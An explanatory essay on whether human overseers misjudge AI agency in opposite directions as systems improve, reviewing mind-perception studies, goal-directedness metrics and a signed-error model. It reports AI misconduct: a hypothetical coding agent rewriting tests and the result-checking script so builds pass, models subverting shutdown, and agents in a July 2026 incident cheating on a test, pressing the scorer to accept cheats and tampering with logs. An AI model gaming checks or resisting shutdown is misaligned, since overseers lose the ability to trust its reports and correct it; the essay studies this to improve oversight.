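# Whether human misjudgement of AI agency changes direction as AI systems improve

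## What it means to misjudge an AI system's agency

People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to judge what a system is doing and, often, for what purpose. They can misjudge the purpose in two directions, by seeing a goal where there is none or by missing one that is there. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have each studied part of this error, often using systems far weaker than those of 2026. Whether the error grows, shrinks or changes direction as AI systems improve remains an open question.

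In a hypothetical case, Marta and Joel supervise the same coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write, run and repair software. Marta finds that a folder of test results has vanished. She concludes that the agent destroyed the record of its failures, and she reports sabotage. The cause is an old cleanup script with a mistyped path, which would have emptied the folder regardless of its contents. On the next shift, Joel finds that the agent has rewritten a test that its code kept failing. He logs the change as a glitch, restores the test and locks the file. By evening the agent has instead changed the script that checks the results, and the build passes again.

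Researchers already plan for cases like Joel's. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a team re-created real incidents with AI agents and had a different model write the tests, as a precaution against a builder that changes the tests or the check on the final state so that its build passes.

### Agency, capability and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to select actions because they serve a goal. The word implies nothing about consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals without human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Attribution is a person's judgement that a system has goals, intentions or plans of its own. Marta's mistake is over-attribution, because she credits the agent with more agency than it showed. Joel makes the opposite mistake,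 under-attribution. Both are overseers, people whose job includes noticing and stopping wrong or harmful behaviour by an AI system. Most volunteers in the relevant experiments are not overseers, which limits what an employer of overseers can learn from their answers.

Agency, capability and autonomy are separate properties, and they need not all rise with each new model. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, and autonomy is how far it operates without human involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They also describe an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. They rate it low on agency and high on autonomy.

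They rate the calculator agent low because it has so few tools for carrying out an intention. This idea of agency differs slightly from the one above, since taking away an agent's web browser limits how it can pursue a goal but need not remove the goal. Still, the example is a caution for overseers, because someone who sees an agent run unattended all night learns about its autonomy but not much about whether it has a goal.

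### When a goal is really there

Calling Marta and Joel mistaken assumes that there is a fact about what the agent was pursuing. The best-known account of what such a fact could be is in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work out the thing's physical makeup and apply the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers designed it, which is enough to predict when an alarm clock will ring, but not what the clock will do when full of liquid helium. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, ask what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals.

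Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but Dennett holds that how well it predicts is an objective matter, and that a system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs and desires. He admitted that this view had won "few converts and many presumed counterexamples". An obvious objection is that even a thermostat would then have beliefs. Dennett accepts this as a degenerate case, and adds that richer systems can pass the test only if they have a good deal of internal organisation. An overseer who wants to anticipate what an agent will do next needs good predictions, and need not decide whether successful prediction is all there is to having a mind. Because predictive success comes in degrees, goal-directedness can be treated as how well a system's behaviour is predicted by supposing that it pursues a goal.

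Two of Dennett's examples fit the two supervisors fairly well. In one, he credits a lectern with the desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world and correctly predicts that it will stay put. Everybody already knew that it would, so the desire adds nothing. Marta's story of sabotage adds nothing either, because we can already predict the deletion from the mistyped path. We can predict equally well from the path that the script will empty the folder on days when every test has passed.

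The other example concerns Martian physicists who can calculate each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but who do not see that he is placing an order. They miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Joel is in a worse position than the Martians, because he cannot do the equivalent calculation for the agent. Calling the behavior a glitch gave him no reason to expect that the agent would change another file once the first was locked. Supposing that it was selecting whatever actions made the build pass would have given him one. An overseer can look for few more useful signs of a goal than an agent reaching the same end by new means after the old means are blocked. One repetition is still weak evidence, because training might have left the agent with only a narrow habit of editing whatever file an error message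 mentions.

Real cases are less clear-cut than Marta's. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen large language models (LLMs), several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Observers could easily read a will to survive into this behaviour. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a test environment where researchers had reported such resistance. The team traced the behaviour to a misguided attempt to complete what the model treated as its main task. The resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that compliance with shutdown took priority.

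Commenters on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* drew opposite conclusions. One argued that the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown would help it, but doesn't consider that a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. Another saw little further evidence of general self-preservation. Under both readings, the model is still pursuing some goal. A person can therefore be right that a system has a goal but wrong about which one, and a scale from too little agency to too much doesn't capture that mistake.

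### Agency and experience

A person either takes Dennett's stance or does not. Theriault and Young (2014) note that psychologists have since found this too coarse for the way people think about minds, and that two dimensions describe it better. This finding comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which visitors to a website compared thirteen characters in pairs, including an infant, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each of the 2,399 completed surveys analysed was about one mental capacity or one personal judgement. The capacity ratings varied along two dimensions, "experience" and "agency". Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and hardly any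 experience.

How much a character was judged to deserve punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with its agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match), while reluctance to harm it correlated with its experience (0.85). Marta and Joel illustrate an error about agency. Whether the coding agent feels anything when its build fails is a question about experience, and they can do their jobs without answering it.

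Even so, mind-perception research defines agency more broadly than the pursuit of goals, since it also counts memory and communication. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring goal pursuit by asking how far an entity can plan and pursue goals, and how far it can control itself. Its 975 participants in the United States gave AI systems low to moderate scores on the average of the two, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. The average is awkward for oversight, however, because it can hide poor self-control. An agent that uses any available means to get a software build to pass would deserve a high score for pursuing goals and arguably a low one for self-control, so its average would look unremarkable.

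### Goals, competence and reliance

Studies often merge three judgements: that a system has goals, that it is competent, and that one may act on its output. These judgements can easily differ. A weak chess program has the goal of winning but plays badly, while a calculator is very good at arithmetic and has no goals. Reliance means acting on a system's output or letting its action go ahead, and it depends on much besides what people believe about the system. A reviewer with forty changes to approve and little time may approve the work of an agent she thinks mediocre, and a careful surgeon may double-check the output of a scan-reading system he thinks excellent.

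Experiments with ordinary users support this. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions and found that perceived competence predicted trust and usefulness but not how human-like the model seemed.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also measured behaviour. They asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and let them change their answers after seeing advice. Participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, but it reproduced earlier participants' answers. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, and people who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said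 they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more willing to follow it (−0.10).

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the mental capacities people attribute to language models separately from their trust in the models' outputs. The study assigned 470 American adults to watch a five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video raised ratings of the models' mental capacities to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Trust in the models' outputs was lower after the companion video (4.31) than after the tool video (4.77).

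Nine months later, 604 new participants watched the same videos, or none, and answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Their answers agreed with Theta's about 74 to 77 per cent of the time, whichever video they had seen, though the machine video made people somewhat warier of self-contradictory answers. The task was low-stakes trivia and involved no oversight, but the result is enough to show that we cannot infer what people attribute to a system from how much they rely on it.

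The scales also do not isolate the attribution of goals. In Colombatto and colleagues' ratings, "planning" belongs to intelligence, along with memory and knowing, so their result cannot separate people who thought ChatGPT had plans from people who thought it knew a lot. In Chen and colleagues' statistical grouping, "having intentions" falls under the emotional capacities. The two studies therefore place closely related items in opposite categories, neither of which is specifically about goals.

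Opposite errors about an agent can lead people to rely on it in the same way. Suppose two reviewers approve an agent's changes without reading them. The first thinks of it as a mere tool with no reason to cut corners. The second thinks of it as a well-meaning colleague who would have mentioned a problem. If the agent is in fact selecting whatever makes the tests pass, the first reviewer has missed its goal, and the second has credited it with a concern for the project that it doesn't have. A researcher who only counted approvals could not tell these errors apart.

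Of four established terms, two describe reliance and two describe attribution. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an automated system's advice even though it is good enough to follow. Neither implies any particular belief about the system's goals. Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics, including minds, to things that are not human. The ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, is the tendency to read understanding or intention into a program because of how it converses. These last two terms leave open how people act on such attributions.

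### Why the direction of the error matters

Someone who runs an oversight team needs to know whether the staff overestimate or underestimate agency, because the two errors call for different training. Staff who overestimate it, like Marta, need practice in checking for dull causes first, such as the script, the permissions or a full disk. Those who underestimate it, like Joel, need to practise asking whether a series of seemingly separate faults could serve a single goal. A course that teaches that AI is only a tool would help Marta but make Joel's judgement worse. If a team includes both kinds of people, the average error in a survey may be close to zero because their errors cancel out.

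The consequences differ as well. Freire and colleagues recount the psychologist Justin Barrett's argument that evolution left people with an overactive detector of agents, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is far less harmful than overlooking a real predator. This bias suits a person who meets a few rustling bushes a day, but an overseer may face hundreds of odd log entries, and a team that escalates them all will soon have no attention left for the one that matters. Yet if the team misses an agent's goal, the agent may keep trying to achieve it, a risk that a missed fault usually doesn't carry.

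An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of the scale this can reach. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents developed a way to cheat on their test within four hours. They then spent days on coordinated efforts to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A single altered log might pass for a bug, but someone who assumed a bug would find it very hard to predict several days of such attempts, all affecting the same score. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several earlier warning signs. That alone does not show under-attribution, because staff can overlook a sign, or lack the authority to act on it,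 without mistaking it for a glitch.

The evaluation organisation METR wants AI companies to investigate which "motives" drove their most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigator with Joel's habits would not think to ask about motives. Someone with Marta's habits would decide what the motives were before reading the logs.

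People also keep habits of this kind after the systems they learned them on have been replaced. An overseer who learned from the chatbots of 2023 that strange output is nearly always a bug may well have been right then. But if the agents she oversees today pursue results across many steps, the same habit leads her to overlook their goals.

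## Attributed agency minus actual agency

We can write the error as a subtraction. Let c be a system's capability, Â(c) the agency that an overseer attributes to the system, and A(c) the agency it actually has. The signed error is then

M(c) = Â(c) − A(c)

M is positive for Marta, who saw sabotage in a broken script, and negative for Joel, who saw a glitch in an agent pursuing a passing build. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism, which errs in Marta's direction, with anthropodenial, which errs in Joel's. Anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, means dismissing a capacity because a system does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. Both terms cover much more than goals.

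The subtraction works only if Â and A are in the same units, and surveys often measure Â alone. Participants in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how far the generative AI systems they use can "make plans and work towards goals". Nobody can check an answer of 60, because nothing in ChatGPT's behaviour corresponds to it. Predictions avoid this problem. If an overseer predicts a 60 per cent chance that an agent will try a new route after the old one is blocked, and the agent does so in 20 of 100 runs, the error is +0.4.

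### Sign changes, turning points and V-shapes

Someone who calls the error non-monotonic could mean that M changes sign, that M has a turning point, or that the size of the error, |M|, falls and then rises. One of these claims can be true while another is false, as two examples with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1 show. In the straight-line example, Â = 0.4 + 0.2c and A = c. In the curved example, Â = 0.4 + 0.3c and A = c², so actual agency grows slowly among weak systems and quickly among strong ones.

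| Capability c | Straight-line: Â | A | M | Curved: Â | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.15 | +0.28 | 0.445 | 0.0225 | +0.4225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 | +0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.80 | −0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 |

In the straight-line example, M equals 0.4 − 0.8c, which decreases monotonically as c rises and crosses zero at c = 0.5. The absolute value of M, however, shrinks from 0.4 to zero and then grows back to 0.4.

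The curved example, M = 0.4 + 0.3c − c², also has a turning point. Its slope, 0.3 − 2c, is zero at c = 0.15, where M peaks at 0.4225. M then falls, crossing zero at c = 0.8 and reaching −0.3 at c = 1. A researcher who tested only systems with c below 0.15 would conclude that over-attribution grows with capability. One who tested systems between 0.15 and 0.8 would see people becoming more accurate as capability rises, and might well expect that to continue.

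The size of the error can also dip without any change of sign. If M = 0.1 + (c − 0.5)², the error falls from 0.35 to 0.1 and rises back to 0.35 as c goes from 0 to 1, and people over-attribute agency throughout. A continuous error that changes sign must pass through zero, so its size always dips there, but a dip alone doesn't prove that the sign has changed. This matters for training. Training people to look for dull causes would help at both ends of this curve, but in the straight-line example it would help with weak systems and do harm with strong ones.

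In both tabulated examples, people's attributions never fall. They rise from 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.7, and the error turns negative only because actual agency rises faster. Anyone tracking attributions alone could easily mistake this rise for growing over-attribution.

Attributions may rise even more slowly than in these examples. *Perceived AGI* (2026) argues that people infer a mind from cues in the interaction and that a very capable assistant can still fail to seem like "a someone". The Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, offers some support. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA outperformed GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), when the models had no prompt to adopt a persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 passed for human significantly more often than ELIZA, though GPT-4.5 did with such a prompt.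 But the judges were deciding whether a program seemed human, and a program can pursue a goal without seeming human.

Researchers could measure capability by benchmark scores or by the length of task a system can finish. If both measures put the systems in the same order, switching between them moves the crossing point along the axis but cannot create or remove a sign change, a turning point or a dip. How people use the attribution scale matters more. If everyone in the straight-line example read the slider generously and answered 0.1 too high, the error would seem to cross zero at 0.625 instead of 0.5. An upward shift of more than 0.4 would hide the crossing.

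### What an average can hide

Suppose half of a team attributes an agency of 0.8 to every system and the other half attributes 0.2, while actual agency again equals c. The average attribution is 0.5, so the average error is 0.5 − c. At c = 0.5 the average error is zero, even though every member is wrong by 0.3.

The average size of the individual errors stays constant between c = 0.2 and c = 0.8, because half of the team becomes more accurate exactly as fast as the other half becomes less accurate. The size of the average error, which a manager would get by averaging the answers first, falls to zero in the middle of that range, even though nobody on the team is right there.

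One person's errors can also cancel out. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) divides "agenticness" into five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. An overseer might overestimate how long an agent remembers its aims and underestimate how readily it pursues them within a single session. A single score combining these errors could be near zero and make the overseer look well calibrated.

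### Capability, knowledge and time

M(c) describes what happens when the system changes. Many studies use a different horizontal axis, such as a person's knowledge of AI, the calendar year, or how long someone has used a system.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) compared people with different levels of strategic reasoning ability in a game against language models. Players try to guess a fixed fraction of the group's average number, so perfectly rational players who expect everyone else to be perfectly rational all choose zero. People with high strategic reasoning ability were more likely than the rest to choose zero. Everyone faced the same kind of opponent, so this doesn't tell us whether anyone would expect more of a better model. Choosing zero may also reflect something other than confidence in the models' reasoning. Of eleven people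 who chose it, six mentioned the models' ability to reason their way there, while four expected the models to cooperate so that several winners could share the prize.

A curve across people cannot be used to infer a curve across systems. In a made-up case, a system's actual agency is 0.5, and attributions to it rise from 0.3 among novices to 0.6 among people with moderate knowledge, then drop back to 0.3 among experts. (Reliance on AI advice may follow a hump of this kind across people.) The error runs from −0.2 to +0.1 and back to −0.2. If attributions stayed the same for a new system, everybody would under-attribute agency to it if its actual agency were 0.7, and over-attribute if it were 0.2. But the original hump does not show how attributions would change with the system.

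A curve across people may even change shape when their tools change. The review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments on logical reasoning problems. Weak performers typically overestimate themselves the most, but this gradient flattened or disappeared among people working with a language model. The participants were judging their own performance, not the AI's goals, so the finding illustrates the risk but doesn't measure M.

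Calendar time is the hardest axis to interpret, because systems, users and public expectations all change together. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) found that judges often mistook real people for machines, and suggests that the reason is changing assumptions about how good AI has become. If so, verdicts can change over the years even when the thing being judged does not, since the human participants had presumably not become more machine-like.

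### A study that would answer the question

In a direct test, the same overseers would predict how several systems of different capability will behave. For example, forty people who supervise coding agents for a living could each read logs from five agents. Each log would stop at certain points, and the overseer would give a probability for each of several next actions, including the one an agent with the suspected goal would take. The researchers would then run the agent a hundred times from each of those points and count how often it took each action.

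If Joel gives a 10 per cent chance that the agent will change another file to make the build pass, and it does so in 70 per cent of runs, his error is −0.6. Marta's theory that the missing folder was sabotage implies that the folder will survive on a day when every test has passed. If she gives that an 80 per cent chance and the script empties the folder every time, her error is +0.8. Listing several actions would also identify people who rightly suspect a goal but pick the wrong one, because they would assign too much probability to the wrong action.

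The researchers would need to vary the order in which each overseer meets the agents. If everyone began with the weakest, any effect of capability would be mixed up with practice. Autonomy would also have to stay constant, so that its effects aren't mistaken for those of capability. Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, in which the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. They illustrate all five with one agent, keeping the model, tools and request the same. The study would instead fix the user's role and change the model.

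Two levels of capability could reveal a change of sign, but finding a turning point requires at least three, and locating it requires more. One of the five "agents" should be a plain script with no goal, to identify people who see goals everywhere. Even the weakest agent should be able to do the tasks, since, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, consistent failure may show a lack of skill rather than a lack of a goal. Otherwise the researchers would set A too low for weak systems, and overseers who judged those systems correctly would appear to over-attribute agency.

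Predictions should cover many kinds of task. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't, so people who predict an agent accurately on one task may not do so on the next. Perfect accuracy is also an unfair standard. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derived bounds on how well past behaviour alone can predict an agent in a new environment, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. Even the best overseer would make some errors because of these limits, but the limits give no obvious reason for the errors to lean one way.

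### How close existing studies come

No study seems to have done all of this. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) comes closest, with an experiment that paid people for predicting an AI's choices. In January 2025, 300 Americans made their own choices in nine economic problems. They then read the instructions the researchers had given a chatbot acting for a busy user, and predicted its average choice in those nine problems and a new one. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

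| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | +24.7 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | −26.3 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | −17.3 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | +41.1 |

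The same people misjudged GPT-4o in opposite directions because their predictions stayed close to what people chose. On a scale from 0 (the average prediction matched the human average) to 1 (it matched GPT-4o), the nine problems scored between 0.08 and 0.20. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. People who used AI more were no more accurate.

The direction of these errors does not by itself show whether people attributed too much or too little agency. In the two bets, GPT-4o staked 12 per cent of its tokens when the odds were barely favourable and 62 per cent when they were good. People expected 36 and 48 per cent. They overestimated the first stake and underestimated the second, but in both cases they underestimated how strongly the model's choices would follow the payoffs, which looks like under-attribution of a goal. The prisoner's dilemma result also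 suggests under-attribution, since defecting earned the user ten more tokens whatever the other player did. However, GPT-4o gave strangers more of its user's tokens than people expected, so anyone who assumed it was simply maximising those tokens would have credited it with too much of that goal.

The study's main limitation is that participants made only one set of predictions, about an unnamed chatbot. Although He et al. also gave the problems to three other models, we cannot tell whether participants would have expected something different from a stronger chatbot. GPT-4o also answered without writing out any reasoning, so participants had no chance to predict how an agent pursues a goal over many steps.

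In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) compared several language models. Respondents estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model on 18,480 of these judgements to imitate the revisions, then scored the resulting beliefs against the answers of eight models. The beliefs fitted GPT-4 best for a user willing to rely on a model at 50 per cent confidence (0.569, against 0.466 for the small model Alpaca), but worst for a user who demands 99 per cent confidence (0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca).

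Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about the largest models when mistakes have serious consequences. The eight scores behind this reversal, at the 99 per cent threshold, lie within 0.013 of one another. Respondents never knew which model they were judging, and the analysis treats them as one average person. The beliefs were also only about whether the models would answer correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI's overall performance by what humans find easy or hard, and so read too much into its failures on easy tasks and its successes on hard ones. This tendency could distort beliefs about competence without affecting beliefs about goals.

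### Models of workers who misjudge AI

Economists and computer scientists have included the signed error in models of work, but there the worker misjudges how often an AI succeeds rather than its agency. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) consider a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In their numerical example, she succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. She gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. They then suppose she believes the AI succeeds 70 or 60 per cent of the time.

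The effect is clearest for a worker who can't spot the AI's mistakes. If her belief about the AI is accurate, she hands over any task that would take her more than 1.4 units of effort, which is the 14 units at stake multiplied by the 10-point difference in success rates. Believing that the AI succeeds 70 per cent of the time lowers that threshold to 0.7, and believing that it succeeds 60 per cent of the time raises it to 2.1. Small errors in belief therefore change who delegates. But workers with accurate beliefs also hand over tasks unchecked when the effort is high enough, and with these numbers their employer loses every time they do. An employer therefore can't infer from unchecked work that staff overestimate the AI.

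Huang and colleagues set the gap of five percentage points by hand, and it does not depend on the AI's capability. Qi and Wang's model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes nearer to M(c), because its gap depends on the AI's scale, s. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how effectively scale turns into success. The worker knows s but mistakes α for α̂. The believed probability of success minus the actual probability is therefore e^(−αs) − e^(−α̂s).

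If α = 1 and α̂ = 2, the gap rises from zero to a peak of 0.25 when s is about 0.69, where the AI succeeds half the time and the worker expects it to succeed three-quarters of the time. The gap then shrinks towards zero as both rates approach certainty, without ever changing sign. If the worker underestimates α instead, the gap is negative but widens and shrinks in the same way. As long as α̂ stays on one side of α, the model cannot turn an overestimate into an underestimate, so it is not evidence about whether such reversals happen.

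Qi and Wang use "non-monotone" to describe the joint performance of worker and AI. Suppose that a worker has 100 hours, that each project takes an hour to set up, and that checking for t hours repairs a failed output with probability 1 − e^(−t). If the AI contributes nothing, she does best by checking each project for about 1.15 hours, which gives her roughly 47 projects and 32 successes. If the AI succeeds 16 per cent of the time but she believes it succeeds half the time, she stops checking, starts 100 projects and gets 16 successes. If she knew the true rate, she could get about 35. When workers underestimate the AI, performance still rises with scale, but more slowly.

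A smaller misjudgement can even lead to worse decisions. He et al. show this with a model of someone who notices only part of an AI's bias. Suppose she notices half of it, her loss from delegating is the square of the bias, and her loss from making her own default choice is 1. With a bias of 2.1, she expects to lose about 1.1 by delegating, so she doesn't. A better AI has a bias of 1.9, which reduces her misjudgement from 1.05 to 0.95. She now expects to lose only about 0.9 by delegating, so she delegates if studying the problem herself would mean a greater loss, and she actually loses about 3.6. An oversight team could make the same mistake with an agent that cheats less often than its predecessor, if the rate of cheating they perceive falls below the level that would prompt them to check.

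## How goal-directed AI systems are

Whether an overseer attributes too much or too little agency to a system depends on how goal-directed the system actually is. Researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour in two main ways. One measures how well a supposed goal predicts what the system does, and the other measures how fully the system uses its abilities to reach a goal that someone has given it. The same behaviour can score quite differently on the two measures.

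### Scoring a goal by its predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse knows where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time.

We start with a candidate goal, here getting the cheese, which we value at +1 for success and −1 for failure. We then work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at each level of competence. Apart from its competence, we assume that its behaviour is as random as possible, so that we build in nothing except the goal (hence "maximum entropy"). For the mouse this gives

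p(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more and more reliably. Finally, we find the β that best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log p_β(a) − log(1/n)) ]

Here a is the action taken, n is the number of actions available, the sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. The best β is log 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

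A mouse that always turned left would be perfectly predictable, but it would score zero for goal-directedness towards cheese, because assuming that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin toss. Marta's cleanup script is predictable in the same way.

If we don't know a system's goal, we can search a class of goals for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small simulated grid, where they widened the target area from one square to four. The agent's goal-directedness score for reaching the target fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The score from the search stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted that well. Similarly, overseers learn little about whether an agent is goal-directed when it completes a task that almost any program would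 complete.

A system's MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. We can always suppose that a system wanted to do exactly what it did, and by that standard every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in computing the score for the text a language model writes. But the score will be too low if we overlook the outcome a system is really pursuing.

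### Separating effort from ability

MEG also mixes up having a goal with being good at reaching it. Suppose that the 80 per cent mouse has a poor nose and can't do any better. It may be trying as hard as the perfect mouse, yet it scores 0.19 instead of 0.69. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

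The mouse with the poor nose now scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.

The hard part is finding out how well a system could do with the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors from that test to simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring skill would get it to 17 centimetres (an invented figure) and it reaches 16, it scores 0.5 because it made half the possible gain over the random average.

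Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

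The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. The score was only loosely related to how well the models performed. The tests took place in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the simulation's responses, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The scores also cover only the goal in the prompt. A model that learned in training to keep its answers short may take too few measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead.

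The agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* coped well when researchers transformed its task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Their argument has roughly five premises:

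1. A behavioural measure tells us how well a formal model, with its own definitions of goal, agent and environment, fits a system.
2. Nobody can pin the goal down. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each of these has further variants.
3. The formal models treat the agent as acting alone. If a second mouse wants the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculation soon becomes intractable unless we assume in advance what sort of game they are playing.
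4. Looking inside the system doesn't help. Very different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse searches for cheese but registers only "something yellow".
5. On Dennett's own account, several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each of them predicts well.

They conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework used to study it, not a property of the system.

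The fourth premise has the weakest support. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They concede that this failure may be due to the classifier. Researchers who look for goals inside a model also often examine its activations, the values it computes while working. Failing to read goals from weights doesn't show that they can't be read from activations.

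The second premise is much harder to dismiss. No amount of watching a mouse eat cheddar will show whether it wanted cheddar or cheese.

### Prediction in new situations

An overseer doesn't need to pin the goal down completely, however, as long as the goal she attributes to the system predicts what it will do in situations she hasn't yet seen. Whether she believes the mouse "wants cheddar" or "wants cheese" matters only if the two lead to different predictions in a situation where she will meet the mouse, and then she can put it in that situation and see what it does.

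To check whether his agent is pursuing a passing build or only has a habit of editing the files that error messages mention, Joel could run it repeatedly with error messages that mention no file. If the agent usually finds another way to make the build pass, an overseer who thought it only had the habit and expected it to fail has under-attributed agency. We can conclude this without settling what the agent "really" wanted.

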